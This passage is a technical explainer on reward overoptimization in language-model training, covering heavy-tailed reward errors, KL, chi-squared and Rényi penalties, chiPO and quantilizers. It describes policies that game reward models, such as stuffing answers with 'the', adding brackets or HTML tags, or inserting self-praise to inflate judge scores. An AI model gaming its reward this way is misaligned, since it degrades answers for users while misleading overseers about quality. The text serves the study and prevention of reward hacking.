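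For power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, so further selection does harm. By their rough rule, an overall correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14 percent but no fewer, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. A proxy that tracks the goal very well on ordinary answers can therefore still be a poor guide to the best ones.

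Kwa and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. Wherever the error's variance was finite, they set the standard deviation of true utility to twice that of the error, so most of the variation in the proxy came from true utility. With normal errors, true utility kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which are both heavy-tailed, true utility rose and then usually began to fall between 100 and 1,000 draws. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above zero.

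If V and X are independent, selection can't make answers worse on average than the reference's. For any given error, passing the threshold requires V to be above some value, which can't lower V's average. If V instead has the heavier tail by the same margin, high scores come mainly from V rather than X, and the selected answers are excellent.

The guarantee no longer holds when the error and the goal are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, while the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is near zero. Selecting for a high measure then drives the goal toward zero, its lowest possible value. With a tail of x⁻³, the average goal among candidates whose measure exceeds 100 is about one millionth. A lighter power-law tail makes this worse in this example,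 because a very large error is then an even stronger sign that the goal is small.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem about the KL penalty proves that these policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa's team acknowledges this and describes them as one of many families of high-scoring policies. If β is fixed, the team thinks reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, and true utility might grow with them.

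Rare answers are hard to find by sampling. In the power-law example, the reference produces an answer that scores above 1,000 once in a billion tries. Ziegler's team trained its policy on two million scored answers, and a sample that size would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including such an answer. A training algorithm that learns only from the answers it samples can't reinforce one it never samples. If it does sample one, a score of 1,000 would stand out in the training log among scores averaging 1.5.

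Best-of-n also uses far more divergence than the theorem's policies. Under the power law, best-of-1,000 raises the average score by about 12 at 5.9 nats, while the construction raises it by 15 at 0.15 nats. Using best-of-n only some of the time, as in an example by Zhang and colleagues, narrows the gap. Using best-of-one-billion for one answer in 100, and an ordinary reference answer otherwise, would raise the average by 13.5 at less than 0.2 nats, but it would take about 10 million samples per answer on average.

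Training can find extreme scores more easily if the error grows gradually with something the policy can change. Kwa and colleagues tested such an error by training a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO. Their proxy reward added two parts: a reward model's score, which stood for true utility, and an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the answer used the word "the". The penalty adjusted automatically toward a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they were full of it, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Because the policy could find this error by adding one "the" at a time, the experiment doesn't show how often training would find errors that it can't approach gradually. Kwa and colleagues also note that the result depends on the training settings.

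Zhang's team made an existing reward heavy-tailed without changing how it ranked answers. They raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Best-of-n would still choose the same answers, because their order doesn't change. The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and set the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 1. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The two separated less clearly with the original scores.

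This is good evidence that the size of extreme scores can matter even when their ranking doesn't. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because raising scores to a high power also makes the largest ones much bigger relative to a fixed β, so the penalty may have been too weak. The team got a similar pattern by adding heavy-tailed random noise to the scores. If that noise was new for each answer, no policy could learn to exploit it, and the harm must have come from disrupted training.

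In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model the policy's raw token numbers without the prompt, so the policy could search for meaningless sequences that scored well. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from an outside reward model rose and then fell. A policy can therefore produce a heavy tail during training by exploiting flaws in a reward model. But the theorem requires a heavy tail among the reference policy's answers, which this experiment does not establish.

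### When the objective favors rare, extreme answers

Kwa's team identifies two changes to the objective that make the failure more likely. One is to cap the divergence, or to adjust β to reach a target divergence, as Ziegler's team did. Suppose true utility is normal with variance 1, the error follows the power law, and the cap is 1 nat. Using the whole nat to favor better answers raises the proxy reward by 1.4. Using it to favor answers with errors above 1,000 raises the reward by about 88, and with errors above one million by about 40,000. An optimizer that could find all these answers would use almost none of the allowed divergence to improve quality. The team therefore expects true utility to stay near its reference level under a cap.

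The other change is to cap the benefit from average reward, for instance by passing the average through an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. A policy that gives rare, extreme answers can bring this function close to 1 with almost no divergence from the reference. Any policy with noticeable divergence would then have a lower penalized score, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the reference and has almost the same true utility as the reference. Capping each answer's score instead prevents this failure because it removes the extreme scores.

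### Real models have finitely many answers

A model with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its actual range.

This is reasonable, because the construction doesn't need infinitely high scores. If the power law stopped at 2,000, giving scores above 1,000 a probability of 0.01 would still raise the mean score by about 13, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. But a finite model can't keep lowering the divergence forever by moving further into the tail.

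A maximum score also means that an optimal policy exists again, and it can differ from the reference much more visibly than the theorem's policies do. Suppose one answer scores 1,000, the reference gives it once in a billion tries, and all other answers score 1.5. With β at 60, the optimal policy gives that answer 1.7 percent of the time, and its divergence from the reference is 0.26 nats. With β at 40, it gives the answer 98.6 percent of the time, and the divergence is about 20 nats. Lowering β by a third therefore turns a rare fault into the policy's usual answer. At the values that Ziegler's team used, 0.1 and 0.03, the policy would give that answer virtually every time, and anyone reading a few samples would notice.

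A cap of 0.26 nats would keep the overrated answer at 1.7 percent, where it is easier to miss. In both cases, the effect on users depends on how bad that answer is, which neither the score nor the divergence measures.

This failure depends on whether a system's reward has heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues expect that some future rewards will, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities such as financial returns. But when they tested two open reward models, they found scores consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are probably not the main reason that quality falls when developers optimize ordinary reward models.

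## Why quality can fall even when errors are light-tailed

If ordinary reward models have light tails, something other than heavy tails must usually cause the fall in quality. The best-supported explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on how good the answer is.

### Looking for a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues could not measure reward errors directly, so they examined the reward scores instead. They used two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat generated from five random starting tokens.

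The team used two standard tools. One of them, the quantile plot, sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank in a sample from a known distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points form a straight line. The exponential distribution is the most useful comparison because it lies on the border between light and heavy tails. A heavy tail makes the points bend upward at the high end. In 30,000 draws, the highest value is typically about 4 for a standard normal distribution, 11 for the exponential and 35 for the power law x⁻³.

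The Hill estimator measures how quickly a power law falls. It divides each of the k highest values by the (k + 1)th highest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. For the power law x⁻³, the estimate is close to 1/3 whatever k is, so a plot of the estimate against k has a long flat stretch. Light-tailed samples don't produce this flat stretch, but neither do some heavy tails, such as e^(−√x), because they aren't power laws. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, which makes it awkward to use on reward models because their zero point is arbitrary.

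The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores on text written by Llama, where the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier suggested a heavy tail, but the team judged the Hill plot consistent with a light tail. The results on Llama's text matter more because a real reference policy doesn't write random tokens.

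A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about texts rarer than one in 16,000, and the policies in the theorem rely on far rarer answers. So the team also searched for inputs that Starling scores highly, using a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. The probability of Llama writing that exact input is e⁻¹³⁴⁰.

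Suppose a policy gives this input 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 · ( ln 0.01 + 1,340 ) = 13.35 nats

and its average score rises by 0.01 · (2.24 + 0.33), or 0.026. The penalized score would improve only with β below 0.002, far less than the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler's team used. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a large gain costs almost nothing.

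Exploiting Starling probably requires less KL divergence than the 13.35 nats, because that figure applies to a single exact sequence. Any exact long text has a tiny probability, but a policy could spread its probability over many similar sequences, and the divergence would then depend on their combined probability under the reference model. The search also could not cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better method might find much higher scores.

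### Later measurements

More recent reward models also appear to have light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The bulk of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

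Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored texts from four language models with a toxicity classifier, which outputs a probability between 0 and 1. A standard fit gave tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, where anything above 0 means a heavy tail and 1 or more means an infinite average. A score that can't exceed 1 can't have an infinite average, so the fit was wrong. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds, which have no upper limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the tails looked light. The estimates also depended on sample size. The difference between two conditions fell from 0.28 in a pilot with 2,000 prompts to 0.01 with 30,000. The problem with bounded scores doesn't affect the measurements by Kwa's team, which used raw rewards with no upper limit.

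*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense from Kwa. It estimated the tail of the scores for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found everything from light to heavy. But it had scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa's sense requires a few answers to score enormously more than the rest. These conditions are nearly opposites, so the variation in *Best-of-Tails* is not evidence that real rewards can defeat the KL penalty.

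Rewards from AI judges often can't have heavy tails. In the math experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the weak judge rated answers from 1 to 5, so it could overrate an answer by at most 4 points. When the policy was trained without a penalty, the judge's ratings rose sharply, while the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. This is strong evidence that overoptimization doesn't require a heavy tail.

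None of these studies measured a reward based on real-world outcomes such as profit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make money from trading, whose reward would be heavy-tailed. Its true utility may also be heavy-tailed, since a very large profit can be real.

A light-tailed score also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error. Suppose a reward model never scores an answer above 3, but a few answers are so harmful that their true utility is −1,000. The errors on those answers are then about 1,000, even though no score looks unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the possibility that any measure's error can have a heavy upper tail if the goal has a heavy lower one. Kwa's team considers it unusual for the two tails to cancel out in the score. This cancellation requires the largest errors to fall on the worst answers, so error and quality must be dependent.

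### The puzzle and its possible explanations

Under the conditions given earlier, optimization should keep improving the answers if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. But Gao's team saw the gold reward rise and then fall, so at least one of those two assumptions must be wrong.

Kwa and colleagues think quality can fall even with light-tailed errors because the errors are not independent of quality. A policy optimized toward high errors may find features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. In Ackermann's experiments, for example, brackets and HTML tags raised the judge's scores for wrong answers.

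Kwa's team also offers two explanations that keep the independence assumption but drop the assumption of light tails. Open reward models may have heavy tails that a better search would find, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. The second is hard to accept as a full explanation, since Coste and colleagues also saw quality rise and then fall with open models. The first remains possible for some reward models, but it can't explain the fall with a judge that only gives ratings from 1 to 5.

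*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an AI judge's error into systematic bias and random noise. The biases include a preference for length, flattery and self-praise. The paper defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias instead of the true reward. A policy can learn to praise its own work, but it can't learn to produce noise that is unrelated to the answer. If self-praise replaces useful content, the judge's error increases while the answer's quality falls.

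### Errors that affect only mediocre answers

Quality can fall even when a reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. True utility V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Both distributions are light-tailed, and the average error is zero at every value of V.

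Now keep only the answers with a proxy reward U above some threshold t. Integrating over V gives these results:

| Threshold t | Share of answers kept | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.00004% | 0.57 |

A mild threshold works well because many of the answers above it are excellent and scored without error. To pass a threshold of 4, an excellent answer needs a true utility of at least 4, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. A mediocre answer needs only a large error, which is far more common because the error has a standard deviation of 2. Mediocre answers therefore make up nearly everything that passes at this threshold, and more than half of the initial gain is lost even without heavy tails.

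At still higher thresholds, true utility slowly recovers. Its limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states. To pass a threshold t, an answer with V = 1 needs an error above t − 1, while an answer with V = 0 needs one above t. Far out in a normal tail, the first is much more likely, so the selected answers concentrate at the top of the range where errors occur. The same effect makes independent normal errors harmless. The limit is also 1 under a KL penalty as β goes to zero.

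The argument still holds after the correction. With independent errors of the same size, true utility would grow without bound. Here its limit is at most 1, and it rises and then falls over the range of thresholds usable in practice.

### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Real reward models show a similar kind of dependence. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem on mathematics and programming problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. Right answers had higher scores on average in every setting they summarized, but for five of the six reward models, the scores of wrong answers were more spread out than those of right answers.

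If errors were independent of quality, right and wrong answers would have equally variable scores, and only their averages would differ. The extra spread among wrong answers is therefore direct evidence that errors depend on quality. It also makes quality rise and then fall as optimization increases, even when the errors have normal tails. Suppose half of the answers are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

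| Keep answers scoring above | Share of all answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 66% |
| 2 | 12% | 64% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 0.9% |

The higher average of the right answers matters most at lower scores, but the wider spread of the wrong answers matters more as scores rise. For example, a score of 6 is five standard deviations above average for a right answer and only four for a wrong one.

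Yano and colleagues derive a rough formula for when the wrong answers catch up under best-of-n. They put the highest right score and the highest wrong score each √(2 · ln n) standard deviations above its mean. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / ( 2 · (difference in standard deviations)² ) )

The crossover, n*, is very sensitive to the standard deviations. For RAMO-Llama3.1-8B on grade-school math, the means differ by 1.2 on average and the standard deviations by 0.48, so n* is about 22. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model on harder problems answered by an older language model, the means differ by 4.4 on average and the standard deviations by only 0.11, so n* is above 10³⁰⁰, which nobody would ever reach. The formula gives only the rough scale of n*, because √(2 · ln n) overstates the highest score when n is small.

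The team found a higher mean for right answers together with a larger spread for wrong ones in 71 percent of the cases it checked. Under this condition accuracy eventually falls, but the fall can come at too large an n to matter. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy over all problems was still rising at the largest n, from 32.6 percent at n = 32 to 37.3 percent at n = 8,192. On the problems where accuracy eventually fell, it went from 15.8 to 3.7 percent. The size of that drop is partly due to how the team chose these problems. With only 10,000 answers per problem to draw from, best-of-8,192 usually picks the highest- or second-highest-scoring answer, and the group consists of problems where those answers tended to be wrong.

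The same pattern can help decide when to stop sampling. Yano's team fits two normal curves to the scores so far, treats the higher curve as the scores of right answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. With a maximum of 8,192 answers, this cut sampling by 21 to 32 percent for the four reward models in the team's detailed comparison, and overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The rule would fail on problems where the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones.

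The scores in this study are only approximately normally distributed. On one set of problems, a plain normal distribution often failed a test of fit, and a skewed one usually did better. The data therefore don't prove that the tails are light, but in most settings the upper tail was shorter than the lower one.

### When more optimization is useless and when it is harmful

Optimizing a faulty measure too far can waste effort or do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish these outcomes by the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring candidates. In the weak version of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and stricter selection is useless, while in the strong version it becomes negative and stricter selection is harmful.

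When errors are independent, the tail of their distribution determines whether the effect is weak or strong. Exponential errors gave the plateau described earlier, which is a weak effect. With normal errors, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Power-law errors can give a strong effect because the average of all errors above some level is proportional to that level. For example, if the probability of an error above x is proportional to x⁻³, errors above 10 average 15 and errors above 9 average 13.5. Suppose a candidate passes when its measure is above 10. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 10, so its measure averages 15 if it passes. A candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 9, so its measure averages only 14.5 if it passes, even though it is the better candidate.

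When the error can depend on the goal, the average goal value can fall without limit. In another example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail gets slightly thicker as the goal value gets worse. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value falls toward minus infinity. Checking only the average and variance of the errors at each goal value would not reveal the problem.

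Feedback between a system and its users could create this kind of error. In one simulation of a recommendation algorithm, the user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen, and the designers' measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. But the version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. The simulation is very simple and isn't presented as evidence about real recommendation systems.

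### When error and quality vary together

Majka and El-Mhamdi extended this work by dropping the independence assumption. They also added a benign version of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates goes to zero but the goal keeps rising. This happens when errors are independent and normal, so a vanishing correlation doesn't prove that optimization has stopped helping.

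Besides the heavy-tailed case described earlier, they work through one in which true utility V and error X are jointly normal, with any covariance between them. For a high threshold t on the proxy reward, the average true utility of the selected answers is about t times

[ Var(V) + Cov(V, X) ] / [ Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 · Cov(V, X) ]

With no covariance, this is the same share as in the earlier Gaussian example. If V has variance 1 and X has variance 0.25, the share is 0.80 with no covariance, 0.70 with a covariance of 0.3 and 1.08 with a covariance of −0.3. A negative covariance raises the share because good answers tend to be underrated, so an answer that still scores highly must be very good.

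Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X, which guarantees a positive share. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light. Their conclusion holds for the case they analyze, but Kwa's footnote shows that it doesn't hold for light tails in general. It can also fail for jointly normal variables when the error varies more than true utility. If X has a variance of 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the share is −0.25, and true utility falls without limit as the threshold rises.

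But such a reward model would be easy to catch, because its scores would be negatively correlated with quality even on ordinary answers. It would do worse than chance at predicting which of two answers people prefer. Under joint normality, true utility changes in proportion to the proxy reward, so it can't rise and then fall as Gao's team saw. That pattern requires errors whose relation to quality changes as scores get higher, as in Kwa's footnote and Yano's data. But a reward model with such errors can look accurate on ordinary answers.

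### Tails or dependence?

On present evidence, dependence between error and quality causes overoptimization more often than heavy tails do. Quality falls even with bounded rewards, which can't have heavy tails, and the reward models that researchers have measured look mostly light-tailed. The experiments that produced the effects of heavy tails made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. The case for dependence is still partly indirect, though, because Yano's data come from best-of-n sampling on problems with right and wrong answers, and none of these studies changed the dependence while keeping the tails the same.

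The two causes need different remedies. If true utility has light tails in both directions, a small KL divergence allows only a small loss of utility, however the errors depend on quality. Raising β or stopping training earlier can then prevent most of the damage, as the penalty did with Ackermann's weak judge. Neither removes the dependence, which requires a better reward model. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that high-scoring answers are at least no worse than others. Heavy tails are a greater concern for agents trained on outcomes like profit, where extreme values are common and a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small loss.

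## Stronger divergences and bounded rewards

The KL penalty fails when reward error is heavy-tailed because a policy can get an enormous reward from very rare answers while its KL divergence barely changes. Developers can switch to a divergence that more heavily penalizes making rare answers much more likely, or they can limit the reward for extreme scores.

### Divergences that charge more for rare answers

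KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's policy and reference probabilities, while chi-squared divergence uses the square of that ratio:

χ² = Σ reference(y) · [ policy(y) / reference(y) − 1 ]²

In the two-answer example, where the reference gives the long answer 10 percent of the time, a policy that always gives the long answer has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the reference gave that answer once in a million tries, the KL divergence would be 13.8 nats and the chi-squared divergence about a million.

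Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order, α, which is above 1 here:

Rényi = ln( Σ reference(y) · [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]^α ) / (α − 1)

Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. It equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio for any answer at infinite α. For a given policy, the divergence never decreases as α increases.

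These measures give very different results from KL divergence in the power-law example, where errors exceed x with probability x⁻³. The policy in that example assigns a total probability of 10/t to scores above a threshold t, which raises the average score by about 15.

| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 11.5 |
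| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 18.4 |

The chi-squared divergence here is roughly the square of the new probability above t, divided by the old probability, or (10/t)² / t⁻³ = 100t. As t moves further into the tail, the policy's KL divergence from the reference falls while the other two divergences rise.

### How far the average reward can move

A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the average reward, provided that the reward has a finite variance under the reference. The proof is short. The change in average reward is the sum of (policy(y) − reference(y)) · U(y) over all answers. Subtracting the reference average μ from every score leaves this sum unchanged, because the differences in probability add up to zero. The change is therefore

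Σ reference(y) · [ policy(y)/reference(y) − 1 ] · [ U(y) − μ ]

This is the reference average of a product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the root mean square of the first bracket times that of the second. These are √χ² and the standard deviation σ, so

change in average reward ≤ σ · √χ²

In the power-law example σ is 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can gain at most 0.87. A gain of 15 requires a divergence of at least 300. The same inequality holds for true utility V and in both directions, so a chi-squared cap, unlike a KL cap, also limits how much true utility a policy can lose when terrible answers form a heavy lower tail.

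A chi-squared penalty also prevents an infinite penalized score. The penalized score can exceed the reference's by at most σ√χ² − βχ², which is never larger than σ²/(4β), so it stays finite at any β above zero. With KL, no value of β guaranteed this.

The bound is useless if the variance is infinite. Suppose errors exceed x with probability x^(−1.5), so their average is 3 but their variance is infinite. If a policy again gives scores above t a total probability of 10/t, the average rises by about 30, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100/√t. The divergence is about 0.1 when t is one million and 0.001 when t is 10 billion, so chi-squared regularization fails here just as KL regularization did.

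A Rényi cap of higher order allows heavier tails. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a cap of order α limits the average reward if the average of |U| raised to the power α/(α − 1) is finite. That power is 2 for order 2 and 1.33 for order 4, so order 4 works for the x^(−1.5) tail but not for x^(−1.2). Every finite order fails for some error with a finite average, and a sample of ordinary answers may not reveal whether the tail is too heavy for the chosen order. Only the infinite order, which caps the largest probability ratio, works whenever the average is finite.

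When the reward is heavy-tailed, capping the Rényi divergence is no longer interchangeable with penalizing it. Suppose that under the x⁻³ power law a policy gives only answers scoring above 1,000. Each of these answers becomes a billion times as likely, so the Rényi divergence is ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, at every order. The average score rises by about 1,500. With β at 1, the penalty is only 20.7, and raising the threshold to one million only doubles it. The penalized score therefore has no maximum, whereas a fixed cap on the Rényi divergence would rule these policies out.

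However, the logarithm that causes this weakness is useful on long answers. Always writing "large" instead of "big" in thirty places, as in the earlier example, adds 21 nats of Rényi divergence at any order but makes the chi-squared divergence about one billion. A chi-squared penalty on whole answers can therefore be enormous for a harmless change of style.

### Where the data are thin

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) makes a case for chi-squared divergence that doesn't depend on heavy tails. It assumes bounded rewards and starts from a different problem, that a reward model learns little about answers that rarely appear in its training data.

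If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε, then by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). Chi-squared divergence therefore measures how well the model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. For example, if the model overrates one answer by 2 points, is right about all others, and the reference gives that answer once in 1,000 tries, ε is 0.063. A policy that gives the answer 10 percent of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats, but the model's average error on its answers is 0.2, close to the bound of 0.21.

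Huang's team illustrates the problem with an example that has four possible answers. A safe answer has a true utility of 0.5, and the reference gives it half the time. Two rare answers have utilities of 1 and 0, and nearly all the remaining probability is on a fourth answer, also with utility 0. If each rare answer has a probability of 1 in 2,000, there is a 14 percent chance that neither appears in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons. The data then can't show which of the two is good, and the fitted reward model may score the bad one above the good one. The table shows the results when it does.

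| Penalty | β | Safe answer | Overrated answer | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL | 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

A β of 0.15 is close to the best choice for the KL penalty. A smaller value puts too much probability on the overrated answer, and a larger one leaves too much on the useless answer. The mixed penalty avoids this trade-off because it reweights high-scoring answers roughly in proportion to their scores rather than exponentially. If scores span a range R, no answer's probability can rise by much more than a factor of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the factor is 21, compared with up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, under KL alone.

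The χPO method applies this penalty in training by changing one line of DPO. It replaces β · ln z with β · (z + ln z), where z is the ratio of an answer's policy probability to its reference probability. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because chi-squared alone can reduce some answers' probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's way of recovering a reward from the policy fails there. χPO also clips very large differences in β · (z + ln z) between two answers.

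The paper proves that, with high probability, the trained policy's true utility is at most a constant times √(C/n) below that of any other policy, where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for that other policy. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose answers the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent, which makes it nearly useless for a large model.

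The guarantee holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and people's choices follow the log-odds formula used to fit reward models. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know, but they can choose β without knowing C and get a somewhat weaker guarantee. The constant in the guarantee also grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. A range of 5 points contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

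The team tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

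χPO is far more forgiving of a small β or a long run. But the best results of the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that χPO can reach better summaries than well-tuned DPO. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. Some of its advantage may therefore come from being a stronger penalty, which a larger β would also provide. χPO is not immune to overoptimization either, since its win rate fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes at the larger β.

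### Rényi penalties in training

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed. Their theory concerns a cap on the divergence. Under a cap of order α, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by an amount proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α − 1))

if its score U is above a threshold t, and never gives it otherwise. At order 2 the factor grows in proportion to the score's lead over t, and at order 3 with the square root of that lead. This slow growth is what limits extreme scores. The paper proves that a fixed cap keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for tails like e^(−√x). It does not prove that true utility rises.

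The experiments used a penalty with β = 1 instead of a cap. The team compared the KL runs described earlier, which used proxy scores raised to powers of up to 10, with runs that used Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, and every 10 steps the team measured the proxy and gold rewards of answers to 128 held-out prompts.

The gold reward collapsed under KL regularization, but with every Rényi order it typically rose and then leveled off. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, the KL curves turned downward once the scores were heavy-tailed, while the Rényi curves kept rising over the range the runs covered. Rényi penalties also prevented the decline in a test on reward-model exploits.

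The pattern is consistent, but the fixed β makes it hard to interpret because larger scores also weaken the penalty. If the original scores were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising them to the 8th power would increase their standard deviation to about 1,400. Keeping β at 1 would then be like cutting it to about 0.0007 on the original scale. A light-tailed reward multiplied by 1,400 might also have caused a collapse.

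Changing the order also changes the strength of the penalty. In the Gaussian example, a policy's Rényi divergence of order α is exactly α times its KL divergence, so order 10 with β at 1 gives the same penalty as KL with β at 10. The Rényi runs may have leveled off simply because the stronger penalty stopped them before the gold reward could fall.

The training algorithm adds another uncertainty. GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group of answers by the group's standard deviation. Zhang's team sampled four answers per prompt, so if it kept this step, no answer could count as more than about 1.7 standard deviations above its group's average, however extreme its score. That would remove much of the change in scale, but also prevent most of the heavy tail from affecting the policy.

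A cleaner test would rescale the transformed scores to a common standard deviation, tune β separately for each divergence, and compare gold rewards at the same proxy reward. Training also looked stable when the experiment was repeated with heavy-tailed noise added to the scores, but those runs used only Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, so they don't show that KL would have done worse. The experiments are good evidence that Rényi penalties can keep training stable at a β where KL fails, but it remains open whether they beat a well-tuned KL penalty.

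### Quantilizers

As the Rényi order α goes to infinity, the exponent 1/(α − 1) goes to zero, and the policy multiplies the reference probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor. This makes it a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference's answers, ranked by proxy reward. A quantilizer is identical to the reference policy when q is 1 and approaches plain maximization as q shrinks.

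Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A designer who forgot to mention crashes may still have examples of ordinary trading, in which crashes are very rare, and a quantilizer stays close to that ordinary behavior.

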